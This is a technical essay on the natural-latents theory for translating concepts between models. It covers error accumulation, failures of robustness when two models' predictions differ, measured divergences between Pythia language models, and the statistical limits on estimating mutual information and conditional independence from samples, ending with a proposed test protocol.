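Extending the latent to explain long-range dependence, as the theory intends, works well for strong dependencies but badly for a large number of faint ones. If a character's name connects two halves of a novel, it belongs in the latent, and including it adds almost no redundancy error because either half reveals it. But suppose the 512 pairs consist of Gaussian variables, each pair sharing 0.01 bits, with its members in different chunks. By the trade-off formula for Gaussian pairs, extending the latent to explain all of them would remove 5.12 bits of mediation error and add about 41 bits to the redundancy error for each chunk, so it would be better to leave them out. How well chunking works for real representations therefore depends largely on whether their dependencies are mostly strong or mostly faint, which is an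 empirical question.

### Chaining results together

Errors also accumulate when a researcher uses one result as the starting point for another. If a latent in one model determines a latent in a second, and that one determines a latent in a third, the errors add:

H(R₃ | R₁) ≤ H(R₂ | R₁) + H(R₃ | R₂)

For a one-bit latent with an error of 0.12 bits at each step, the bound reaches 1.08 bits after nine steps and becomes vacuous, since it exceeds the one bit the latent can hold. The true error grows more slowly. If each step independently flips the bit 1.6 percent of the time, which is about 0.12 bits of error, then after nine steps the bit is wrong about 13 percent of the time and 0.55 bits of uncertainty remain. When all the models assign the same probabilities to the same two observables, no chain is needed because the central theorem applies directly to the first and last models.

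Joining results about different parts of the data similarly increases the error bound. The March 2025 draft includes a rule for combining two diagrams that share some variables. The combined diagram's error is at most the sum of the two diagrams' errors, plus the error in assuming that each diagram's unshared variables are independent of the other's given the shared ones.

With many latents over the same two chunks, it is better to apply the theorem once to all of them than to each separately. Suppose someone wants to know whether a network's activations determine 100 independent one-bit concepts. The activations have a mediation error of 5.12 bits, and each concept can be determined from either chunk with an error of 0.001 bits. Applying the theorem to each concept separately gives a bound of 5.122 bits, which is vacuous for a one-bit concept. If the theorem is applied to all 100 at once,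 the redundancy error is at most 0.1 bits for each chunk, so the bound is 5.12 + 0.2 = 5.32 bits out of 100. The activations must therefore contain at least 94.68 bits of information about the concepts. However, the bound doesn't identify which concepts are missing, so a researcher interested in only one, such as honesty, would learn very little from it.

Some results multiply errors instead of adding them. Converting a stochastic latent into a deterministic one multiplies the error bound by 96, so stochastic errors totaling 0.02 bits give a bound of 1.92 bits. For a one-bit concept, that bound is vacuous even before the researcher compares two models.

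## Comparing two models whose predictions differ

Every bound so far assumes that both models assign the same probabilities to the observables. No two separately trained networks do, and neither do a network and a person. Wentworth and Lorell claim robustness only to errors in the naturality conditions. One reader of their paper hoped the theorems would also tolerate small differences in predictions. Then, if a superintelligent system predicted some part of the world only a little better than people do, its concepts for that part might have to translate approximately into ours. The reply was that the theorems don't always hold when the models agree only approximately. Wentworth had already published a counterexample in June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

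### A channel that may be broken

A communication channel takes in X₁, a string of a million random bits, and puts out X₂, another million bits. If the channel works (P₀), X₂ is a copy of X₁. If it is broken (Q₀), X₂ is random and unrelated to X₁. Alice is almost certain that it works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵:

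P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀

1. Alice expects the strings to match. Bob's probability for any particular matching pair is about 2⁻⁵⁰ times hers, so D(P ‖ Q) is about 50 bits.
2. Bob expects the strings to differ. Alice's probability for any particular pair that differs is about 2⁻⁵⁰ times his, so D(Q ‖ P) is also about 50 bits.
3. Alice uses X₁ as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X₂ reveals it unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits are missing. The redundancy error is about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or 2⁻³⁰ bits.
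4. Bob uses a constant. It is trivially redundant, and its mediation error is the information that he expects the strings to share, which is again about 2⁻³⁰ bits.
5. Both latents are therefore natural to within a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

For an N-bit channel and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits in each direction, the naturality errors are about N × 2⁻ᴹ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If the errors are held fixed, each extra bit of divergence doubles the possible difference between the latents, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

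The failure occurs because Bob and Alice each average the mediation error over the cases they expect. Bob thinks the strings are very unlikely to match, so his error is tiny. Over the cases Alice expects, the same constant leaves a million bits of dependence between the strings unexplained.

A lemma in the appendix to Wentworth and Lorell's paper, called factorization transfer, shows how much depends on that billionth of a bit. If a diagram holds exactly in one model, it holds in another to within the KL divergence between them. Suppose that Bob's latent B mediates exactly in his model, and that someone computes B by his rule on data drawn from Alice's distribution. By the lemma, B still mediates to within D(P ‖ Q), and the central theorem then gives

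H(A | B) ≤ D(P ‖ Q) + 2ε_red

where Alice's distribution supplies the averages. In the channel example, B can therefore miss only about 50 of the million bits. An exact mediator has to contain the message whenever the channel works, however unlikely Bob considers that. A recurrent network's state mediates exactly over text that the network writes, so this bound applies to it. But 50 bits of slack is useless to someone asking about a one-bit concept.

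Without exact mediation, two models' latents can still differ greatly even when the divergence between the models is small. Suppose Bob's beliefs are unchanged, but Alice now thinks the channel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. The divergence is 0.04 bits in one direction and 0.001 in the other. Let Alice's latent be the message if the strings match and blank otherwise. Its redundancy errors are 0.011 bits and its mediation error is negligible. Yet it contains 1,000 bits on average, none of which are in Bob's constant. In this version, though, the constant misses something in only one case in a thousand.

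### How far apart trained networks are

Suppose, for illustration, that two language models differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token. If the gaps add up over a text of 1,000 tokens, the total is 50 nats, or about 72 bits, which is more than the gap between Alice and Bob.

Measured gaps are larger. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares models on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. It estimates each divergence from how much the difference between two models' log-probabilities varies from text to text, an approximation that works best for similar models. Several of the comparisons use Pythia, a family of open language models released with copies saved at many points during training. The last column of the table multiplies the paper's results by the average text length.

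| Models compared | Bits per byte | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| One Pythia training run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 | 10–50 |
| Pythia models with different random seeds | about 0.1 | about 100 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15–1.7 | 150–1,650 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 390 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits (median) | 0.44 | 430 |
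| Random pairs of the same model type (median) | 0.95 | 920 |
| Random pairs across all types (median) | 2.2 | 2,100 |

If a token averages four bytes, the illustrative 0.05 nats per token is about 0.02 bits per byte, which is the gap between two points in a single training run. Two models that differ only in their random seed would be about 400 bits apart over 1,000 tokens.

Better predictions don't guarantee closer agreement between models either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Up to about step 256, the runs grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way. After that, the runs of the larger models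 slowly grew more alike again, but those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Every model's predictions of real text improved throughout. These models are small by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones would agree more closely.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the runs' predictions differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the predictions differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. This is awkward for the theory, because a topic that connects two distant passages shows up mainly in words like these.

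However, a large divergence doesn't prove that the latents differ. Suppose Alice and Bob agree completely about the bag of dice, but each batch of rolls comes with 500 unrelated coin tosses. Alice thinks the coin is fair, and Bob thinks it lands heads 65 percent of the time. Over the 1,000 tosses their models diverge by about 68 bits, yet the type of die is an equally good natural latent for both. Rounding may have a similar effect. It changes the predictions more than a change of seed does, but few people would expect it to replace a network's concepts. A researcher would need to know how much of the divergence concerns the dependence between X₁ and X₂, and neither set of measurements isolates that part.

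### Another measure of closeness

The first remedy considered in the 2024 post is to stop using KL divergence to compare the models. Alice's and Bob's predictions about the channel are obviously very different, and 50 bits seems small only in comparison with a million bits. Wentworth was reluctant to give up KL divergence because he wanted to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which requires bounds in terms of information.

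An obvious alternative is total variation distance, the largest difference t between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Approximate agreement is enough if we use this distance and measure error as the probability of a wrong guess. Suppose Alice computes her latent as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂), and the two answers differ with probability δ in her model.

1. In Bob's model, the two answers differ with probability at most δ + t.
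2. If B mediates exactly in Bob's model, the two answers are independent given B.
3. Two independent answers can match no more often than the likelier answer's own probability allows. So the best guess at f₁(X₁) from B is right at least as often as the two answers match.
4. Someone who knows B therefore guesses Alice's latent, as computed from X₁, wrongly at most δ + t of the time.

If B has a mediation error of ε bits, the bound rises by at most 0.59√ε, so an error of a billionth of a bit now has almost no effect. In the bag of dice with five rolls per batch, suppose Alice thinks that half the dice are loaded and Bob thinks that 51 percent are. Then t is at most 0.01 and δ is about 0.0001, so Bob's latent gives the wrong type of die about 1 percent of the time.

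For the channel, t is almost 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Lorell later used in his resampling theorem, is also close to its maximum of 1 bit.

However, t can be large for long texts. By a standard inequality, t is at most √(d/2) when the KL divergence is d nats. At 0.05 nats per token, this bound is 0.16 for one token and 0.5 for ten, and it reaches 1 at 40 tokens, beyond which it no longer restricts t. When the gaps are spread fairly evenly, t does approach 1, because anyone with both models and a long enough text can tell which model wrote it. Chunking is used because redundancy usually requires long passages, but keeping t small requires short ones. The remedy therefore works for models that are nearly indistinguishable on a whole passage, and the measured gaps suggest that separately trained networks are not that similar.

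A reader of the post proposed a distance under which two models are close if they lead to similar policies. This would put Alice and Bob far apart, since only Alice would send anything through the channel. Nobody in the discussion turned the proposal into a theorem.

### A latent that survives small updates

Another remedy is to keep KL divergence but place a stricter requirement on the latent. Wentworth proposed the resampled latent X′, the list of redrawn observables. In Alice's model the two redrawn strings are almost always copies of the message, and in Bob's they are almost always noise, so the information content of X′ still differs between the models by about a million bits. But Wentworth calculates that what a given value of X′ implies about the data differs between the two agents by only about 100 bits on average. For example, if the redrawn strings match, both agents conclude that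 the channel worked and that the message was that string.

Two models that differ by only 100 bits can still disagree completely. Suppose the redrawn strings are a and b, which don't match. Bob expects a mismatch and infers nothing about the original data from it. Alice considers a mismatch almost impossible, and her model implies that the original pair was (a, a), (b, b) or (b, a), with equal probability.

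In July 2024 Wentworth added a general bound to the post. For n observables,

E[ D(P[X′ | X] ‖ Q[X′ | X]) ] ≤ n · D(P ‖ Q)

The left side compares the two agents' rules for drawing X′, averaged over Alice's distribution. We can prove the bound by splitting D(P ‖ Q) into the divergence over every observable except Xᵢ and the expected divergence over Xᵢ given the rest. The second part is the divergence from one redraw, and it can't exceed D(P ‖ Q). Summing over n redraws gives the factor of n.

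Wentworth called the bound mediocre and expected that someone could greatly improve the factor, because the part the proof discards should usually be the larger one. For the channel, the discarded part is zero, since both agents assign the same probabilities to either string on its own, so the bound of 100 bits is exact. The same can happen with any number of observables. Suppose Alice is almost certain that the last of n long strings is a bit-by-bit parity check on the others, and Bob is almost certain that it is random. Both agents assign the same probabilities to any n − 1 of the strings, so every redraw adds the full divergence. Wentworth could still be right about highly redundant data, where most of the observables would reveal most of the disagreement. At 72 bits of divergence, the bound is 72,000 bits for 1,000 separate tokens and 144 bits for two chunks.

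*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (August 2024) suggests requiring instead that a latent stay natural as the weights of a mixture change. It averages several distributions P₁, ..., Pₖ with weights α₁, ..., αₖ and fixes one rule for computing the latent from the data. If the errors stay below ε for every choice of weights, they stay below ε for each distribution by itself, since one choice puts all the weight on that distribution. For redundancy, an error below ε at a single choice of weights is enough to bound the error under each Pⱼ by ε/αⱼ, because the mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors.

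The post also bounds the separate mediation errors if the mixture's error has zero gradient, meaning that small changes in the mixture weights leave that error unchanged to first order. But the separate errors can still be large if the gradient is zero only at one set of weights. For example, an equal mixture of a distribution in which two fair bits always match and one in which they always differ gives two independent bits. A constant therefore mediates with zero error and zero gradient under the mixture, but its error under either distribution alone is a full bit. A zero gradient does guarantee that the mediation error under Pⱼ is at most ε + log₂(1/αⱼ), which is exactly 1 bit in this example.

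A reader illustrated the requirement with a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. A latent for "market factors" is robust only if every model in the average accounts for those factors. If one model just produces random prices, changing its weight shows that the latent is not robust.

For the channel, the requirement rejects both original latents, because moving a little weight from one hypothesis to the other changes their errors at a rate of about a million bits per unit of weight. It accepts the latent that contains the message if the strings match and is blank otherwise. Under any weights, this latent has almost no mediation error and a redundancy error of at most 1 bit. With Alice's or Bob's own weights, the error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, far below the 2⁻³⁰ bits of their original latents. Both agents could therefore adopt this latent, computed by the same rule, and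 keep their beliefs about the channel, though the counterexample shows that the present conditions don't require them to adopt it. It is unknown whether informative latents for real networks can stay natural over a wide range of weights on the hypotheses.

### Sharing a distribution or the data

The 2024 post also suggests defining everything relative to one true distribution, which both agents try to learn. The central theorem then applies unchanged, provided that both latents have small errors under the true distribution. If the channel works, Bob's constant fails this condition by a million bits, so the apparent failure of translation is due to Bob's mistake.

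This approach is practical for networks because a researcher can run two of them on the same collection of texts and measure both latents. A network's state is no longer guaranteed to mediate exactly, since the network didn't generate those texts, but by factorization transfer the mediation error is at most the divergence of the true distribution from the network's. The researcher also can't detect a dependence that appears once in 10¹⁵ texts, but missing it will rarely matter if the texts come from the distribution she cares about. A bigger concern is that the result holds only for that kind of text.

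Wentworth and Lorell have another version of the theory that uses algorithmic information instead of probabilities. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string mediates if, together with a separate remainder for each piece of data, it forms a description of all the data of nearly the shortest possible length. A string is redundant if, for each piece, it and a remainder form a description of that piece of nearly the shortest possible length. If the two descriptions exceed the shortest possible length by ε and ε′ bits, then some program of length O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)) computes the redundant string from the mediating one.

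In the channel example, once the strings arrive and match, the shortest description contains the message once and uses it twice. Alice and Bob then find the same latent, whatever they expected beforehand. Bob's doubts add only about 50 bits to his description, compared with the million bits he saves.

In the 2025 discussion of the paper, somebody cited this version as a way around the agreement problem. A reader objected that it still requires both agents to observe the same data, although their background knowledge can differ if the error terms are larger. The objection is correct, since this version requires agreement about what happened instead of agreement about probabilities. That may be acceptable for two networks trained on the same texts, but it is a much stronger assumption for a network and a person. This version is also hard to use in practice, because no algorithm can find the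 shortest program in general and nobody trains networks to look for it. For a million bits of data, log₂ K(x) is about 20 bits, and the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant, so it can't establish anything about a one-bit concept.

### Whether the disagreement is a fault

Some readers doubted that the counterexample needed a remedy. One argued that the size of a message has no fixed relation to how much it should change a person's concepts. In this reader's example, there are two competing theories of how to predict the activity of a human brain, and a new paper describes a compact experiment that decides between them. Anyone who read the paper should reorganise their whole picture of the brain, and the abstract might be enough for someone who trusts the researchers. Another reader compared such changes to phase transitions and would worry only if they were common.

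This is a good defence of Alice and Bob as reasoners. They disagree about whether the channel works, and someone who believes it is broken can reasonably have no use for the message as a concept. The defence is less helpful to anyone who wants a guarantee, because people most want to translate an AI system's concepts where the system may know something they don't. A system that initially agreed with its users about the observables could lose that agreement after gathering 50 bits of evidence.

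A further suggestion was that a sensible agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a latent for each and assign probabilities to the hypotheses, rather than derive one latent from their average. For the channel, this amounts to the latent that either contains the message or is blank. But no theorem shows that training produces networks that do this.

It is also unclear whether real training sets differ in the way that Alice's and Bob's beliefs do. One commenter thought that the training data of two language models, or a language model's data and a person's experience, are probably close by some measure other than KL divergence. The example offers some support for this, because a single transmission through the channel would provide nearly a million bits of evidence about whether it works, and whichever agent was wrong would immediately change its belief. The disagreement can last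 only if neither agent has relevant data or at least one has failed to learn from it.

Text contains a less extreme version of the channel. Some documents repeat a long passage word for word. Suppose one network assigns substantial probability to such repetitions and another assigns very little, but both predict the rest of the passage correctly after its first few repeated words. On those documents the two networks differ by only a few bits, at the start of the repetition, while the two halves of the document may share thousands of bits through the repeated passage. If repetitions are rare enough in the second network's distribution, a latent that ignores them passes both naturality tests there, but it would fail on the first network's documents.

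## Measuring the conditions from samples

The earlier examples specified all the probabilities, so the errors could be calculated from formulas. With a trained network, a researcher has only a finite sample of texts or images and the activations the network computes from them, so she has to estimate the mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), and the two redundancy errors, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

Applying the central theorem requires an upper bound on the error in each condition, since an underestimate would give a guarantee that doesn't hold. Showing that a latent fails the conditions requires lower bounds. Upper bounds on redundancy errors are easy to get, but most of the other bounds provably can't be obtained by any method without further assumptions.

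### Redundancy from a classifier

Suppose the latent has finitely many values. The researcher trains a classifier q that reads X₁ and gives a probability to each value, then measures its average loss on new data:

E[−log₂ q(Λ | X₁)] = H(Λ | X₁) + E[D(P[Λ | X₁] ‖ q)]

The last term is never negative, so the loss is an upper bound on the redundancy error. A bad classifier only makes the bound looser. A low loss therefore shows that the redundancy error is low, no matter how she built the classifier, but a high loss may just mean that the classifier is weak.

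The sampling error is also manageable. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a confidence interval for a loss that can't exceed F. With N samples, the true average lies within F√(ln(2/δ) / (2N)) of the measured average with probability at least 1 − δ. If the classifier gives every value a probability of at least 0.001, F is about 10 bits. At 99 percent confidence, the margin is 0.16 bits with 10,000 texts and 0.016 bits with a million, which is precise enough for a one-bit concept.

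### Why mediation is harder

The mediation error is a difference between two entropies:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = H(X₂ | Λ) − H(X₂ | X₁, Λ)

A model trained to predict X₂ from Λ gives an upper bound on H(X₂|Λ). But an upper bound on the difference H(X₂|Λ) − H(X₂|X₁, Λ) also requires a lower bound on the second term, which means showing that no predictor given X₁ and Λ could do better than that bound. This is hard because X₂ might look random but be the output of a pseudorandom generator whose key appears in X₁. McAllester and Stratos compare proving a lower bound on entropy to proving that no superintelligent predictor exists, and conclude that it is unsurprising that such proofs are infeasible.

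Dependence can also be too rare to observe. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) constructs two variables that are independent except with a tiny probability ε, when one equals the negative of the other to within e⁻ᵃ. Their mutual information is at least aε nats. If ε is one in a billion and a is 10¹², that is at least 1,000 nats, yet a million samples would have a 99.9 percent chance of containing no such pair.

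This construction needs numbers of unlimited precision, so it matters less for text. A passage of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold at most about 7,800 bits. If a million texts contain no case of some dependence, it almost certainly occurs in fewer than three texts per million and adds at most about 0.02 bits. The pseudorandom generator is a more serious problem, because the dependence it creates could be present in every sample without anyone recognising it.

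### Tests of conditional independence

Statisticians usually treat mediation as a hypothesis to test. A test has level α if it reports dependence with probability at most α whenever the observables are independent given the latent. Its power is the probability that it reports dependence when they aren't. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test with level α for every conditionally independent distribution with a density has power at most α against every conditionally dependent distribution with a density. This holds for any sample size, even if all the variables lie within known limits. At the usual level of 5 percent, such a test would detect even a large failure of mediation no more often than a test that ignored the data and reported dependence 5 percent of the time.

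*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with a conditioning variable whose thirtieth decimal place affects two other variables. Those two look strongly dependent and the conditioning variable looks irrelevant, but they are independent given its exact value. Similarly, a latent that seems to leave dependence unexplained might explain it in digits that nobody has examined. The theorem therefore prevents us from refuting the claim that a latent is natural as much as it prevents us from confirming it.

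Shah and Peters required a test to keep its false alarm rate at or below α at every sample size. A weaker requirement is that, for each distribution separately, the false alarm rate eventually falls to α. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) settled an open question by showing that no test meeting this weaker requirement can eventually detect every dependence. For any such test, there are dependent distributions for which its long-run power is arbitrarily close to α. However, some tests that meet the requirement have long-run power above α for every dependent distribution.

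All of this assumes a continuous conditioning variable. Activations stored as 16-bit numbers are discrete, and for discrete latents Sutherland proves that valid tests exist that eventually give the right answer. These tests compare texts that have the same latent value, so the sample has to contain repeated values. A layer of 4,096 units with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states, and two different texts would practically never produce the same one.

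Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, calculate how many samples are enough to distinguish exact conditional independence from a conditional mutual information of at least ε. The table applies their formula, without constants and logarithmic factors, to two yes-or-no features, one from each observable, with ε = 0.01 and a latent made of binary units.

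| Binary units in the latent | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 10⁴ |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 40 | 5 × 10¹² |
| 4,096 | 10¹⁰⁵⁹ |

Seyfried and colleagues conjecture that no test could do much better in the worst case. Testing real activations would take fewer samples, because some patterns occur more often than others. Even so, judging by the table, a direct test seems practical for a latent of ten or twenty bits but infeasible for a whole layer.

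Many practical tests avoid needing repeated values by predicting each observable from the latent and checking whether the prediction errors are related. According to He and colleagues, inaccurate predictions are the main cause of false alarms in these tests, because any effect of the latent that both predictions miss looks like dependence. Shah and Peters's test is valid if the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors (measured from the true conditional averages) shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of samples. With a million texts and two equal errors, each error would have to be well below 0.001 of the feature's variance, which is hard to achieve with a regression on 4,096 activations.

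### Lower bounds that stop at 47 bits

McAllester and Stratos's main theorem limits any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound is correct at least 99 percent of the time for every distribution, then for N ≥ 50 the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96 percent, however large the true mutual information is.

The proof depends on whether any texts in the sample repeat. A million texts will probably all be different whether they come from an essentially unlimited supply or from a fixed list of 150 trillion, so the sample can't be used to tell the two sources apart. Choosing a text from the list takes only 47 bits, so no reliable method can certify more than 47 bits from such a sample.

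With a billion samples, a researcher can certify at most 67 bits of dependence, and certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples. Two halves of a layer with several thousand units could easily share 1,000 bits, since each half may identify the whole input. A researcher therefore can't certify how much dependence the halves have, or that a large latent accounts for most of it. The limit doesn't affect claims about a few bits.

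Estimates without a guarantee can be higher. McAllester and Stratos use one model to predict a text alone and another to predict it from a related text, then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. For pairs of related news articles, the difference was about 120 bits, although their theorem implies that certifying 120 bits would take about 10¹⁷ pairs. For randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, the difference was −2.4 bits. An error of that size is small compared with 120 bits, but it is larger than the information in a one-bit concept.

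### Activations with unlimited precision

A network without built-in randomness always computes the same activations from the same input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that this makes the mutual information between the input and a layer useless as a measurement. With continuous inputs and a smooth, strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, the mutual information is infinite. With discrete inputs, it equals the entropy of the input for all but a negligible set of weights, so training does not change it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the same result for the leaky ReLU activation function.

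Earlier researchers had reported that this information falls during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that those results came from rounding the activations into bins. The binned estimates measured how closely the activations for different inputs clustered, and they depended on the bin size. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes that if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, the estimate can be close to zero.

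The redundancy error has the same problem. Suppose the latent is one activation with a standard deviation of 1, and X₂ predicts it with a typical error of 0.1. The table shows the results for different rounding steps.

| Rounding step | Entropy of the latent | Redundancy error | Information shared with X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 bits | 0.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 0.1 | 5.4 bits | 2.1 bits | 3.3 bits |
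| 0.01 | 8.7 bits | 5.4 bits | 3.3 bits |

The shared information settles at 3.3 bits, while each extra decimal digit adds 3.3 bits to the error. For 4,000 such units with independent prediction errors, the total redundancy error would be about 1,000, 8,000 or 21,000 bits, depending on the rounding. The choice of rounding is therefore part of the definition of the latent, and a claim that "the layer" is or isn't redundant is meaningless unless the rounding is specified.

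Goldfeld and colleagues instead add random noise to every unit during training and use, which makes the mutual information finite. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the number of mistakes from 50 to 51, and a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. Rounding has an advantage over noise for natural latents because a rounded activation can be a deterministic latent, while a noisy one can only be stochastic.

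Size remains a problem even with noise, because the estimator's error bound contains a term proportional to cᵈ/√n, where d is the number of units, n is the number of samples and c is a constant. For one small network, the bound required 4 billion samples, though 4 million gave stable results in practice. For 4,096 units, even if c were only 1.01, it would require about 10³⁶ samples to guarantee an error within one nat.

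### Using the network's own probabilities

These limits apply to someone who has samples from an unknown distribution. The best reply is that the theorems don't concern an unknown distribution, because mediation is a condition on each agent's own model. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, a reader asked whether it was enough for the agents to believe that the observables are independent given their latents, and was told that it was. With a language model, a researcher can generate as many texts as her computing budget allows and calculate P(X₂ | X₁) exactly by multiplying the next-token probabilities.

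This provides the entropy that nobody could bound from samples. Suppose the latent is a rounded function of X₁, so that H(X₂ | X₁, Λ) = H(X₂ | X₁). She trains a second language model, q, to predict X₂ from the latent without seeing X₁. Then

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ E[log₂ P(X₂ | X₁) − log₂ q(X₂ | Λ)]

The right side is how much worse the second model, q, predicts the continuation than the original does. It equals the mediation error plus any loss from training q imperfectly, so it is an upper bound on the mediation error. A hidden pseudorandom generator no longer matters, because if the original network can't use the key, the network's probabilities don't depend on the key. For a latent computed from both passages, the bound needs one more term, H(Λ | X₁), which a classifier already bounds from above.

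The bound is still an average over sampled texts. If the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 bits across texts, a million texts would give a standard error of 0.03 bits. A guarantee that assumed nothing about the spread would be much weaker. If q gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, the summed KL divergence over 500 tokens can reach 10,000 bits, and the margin of error for a million texts is about 16 bits at 99 percent confidence. The 0.03-bit figure assumes that no extremely rare texts have enormous gaps.

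A researcher can also use the network's probabilities to certify some failures of redundancy. She keeps most of X₁, has the network write 63 alternative endings for it, and calculates how probable X₂ is after each of the 64 versions. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability that each version was the one that came before X₂, and so the exact probability of each latent value. Knowing the 64 versions as well as X₂ can't increase the average uncertainty about the latent, so the average uncertainty that remains is a lower bound on H(Λ | X₂). For example, if X₂ is always equally likely after all 64 versions, and the versions are spread evenly over four latent values, the redundancy error is at least 2 bits.

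### Sums that remain too large

The network gives the probability of a continuation after one particular beginning. The continuation's probability without any beginning is a sum over every possible X₁, and there are about 10²³⁴⁹ passages of 500 tokens, so the researcher can't calculate I(X₁; X₂) exactly. McAllester and Stratos show that knowing the joint distribution doesn't help much by itself. If one can only sample from the separate distributions of X₁ and X₂, the largest lower bound one can guarantee from N samples is ln N nats, which is about 20 bits for a million samples.

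The exact distribution of X₂ given a small latent is also a sum, over all the beginnings with that latent value. Several methods avoid Shah and Peters's result by assuming this distribution is known. One, from *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025), redraws one variable given the latent and checks whether swapping the new values for the old ones changes the test statistic. Its power tends to 1 as the sample grows. To redraw X₂, the researcher could generate beginnings until one has the right latent value, then let the network continue it. For a latent with k equally likely bits, this takes an average of 2ᵏ attempts, or about a thousand for ten bits and a trillion for forty.

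Leaving out some text between X₁ and X₂ reduces purely local dependence but causes the same difficulty. To calculate P(X₂ | X₁), she would have to sum over everything the network might have written in the gap. She could instead use the probability of X₂ given both X₁ and the actual gap text. The result would still be an upper bound, but it would include all the information the gap provides about X₂.

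The reply doesn't help if the observables are two halves of a layer, because the network gives no probability for one half given the other. Nor does it help with an image classifier, which gives no probabilities for pixels. If people wrote the texts, we can't read off their probabilities, so H(X₂ | X₁) is again the entropy of an unknown distribution and we lose the upper bound on mediation.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

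When the dependence is simple, recent estimators work far better than the worst-case theorems suggest. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that the number of samples needed depends on how many dimensions the shared information has, not on how many the data has. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions per variable, they obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. Their procedure stops training early, repeats the estimate on subsets of the data, corrects for the bias this reveals, and either reports a confidence interval or marks the result as unreliable.

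*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) uses a similar approach to count the shared dimensions. It compresses each variable to a few dimensions, then adds more until the estimated mutual information stops rising. In tests where the variables shared 2 bits through four hidden dimensions, one version of the method correctly found four. A researcher could use this method to estimate how large a candidate latent needs to be before looking for it.

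Relying on these methods is somewhat circular. They work when a few dimensions account for the dependence, which is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis about the world. If the hypothesis is false for a network's activations, the estimates will be unreliable, although the consistency checks should detect many of these cases.

Other work extends the reply to image generators. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates mutual information from a difference between entropies learned by a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. *FMMI* (2025) trains a related kind of model to transform one distribution into another, and proves that the training error limits the error of its estimate if the true distributions are smooth enough. *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (2025) learns the features for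 its independence test from the data. All three methods still need assumptions about the distribution.

### A test protocol

A first test should use a language model's own text and a latent small enough for values to repeat. The sizes below are illustrative.

1. Generate ten million texts. Let X₁ be about 500 tokens ending at a paragraph break, so that the latent doesn't have to record an unfinished sentence, and let X₂ be the next 500 tokens.
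2. Take the activations at the last token of X₁ in one layer, choose eight directions, and round each to four levels. This gives a latent of at most 16 bits with 65,536 possible values, or about 150 texts per value. A commenter on the theory suggested training a network to find latents by rewarding conditional independence and penalising extra information, and one could choose the directions that way. The choice has to be final before anyone generates the test data.
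3. Train a classifier to predict the latent from X₂. Its loss is the upper bound on H(Λ | X₂), while H(Λ | X₁) is zero because X₁ determines the latent.
4. Train a second language model to predict X₂ from the latent, and a third with the same design to predict X₂ from nothing. How much worse each one does than the original is an upper bound on the mediation error, for the latent and for a constant respectively.

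The comparison with a constant has a simple form. For a latent computed from X₁, the three errors add up to less than a constant's by exactly

H(Λ) − 2H(Λ | X₂)

The latent is therefore better than a constant only if X₂ reveals more than half of the latent's information. Suppose the latent has 14 bits of entropy. If X₂ leaves 3 of those bits uncertain, the latent is better by 8 bits. If X₂ leaves 8 uncertain, the latent is worse by 2 bits, however much the two passages share. A weak classifier can only make the latent look worse than it is.

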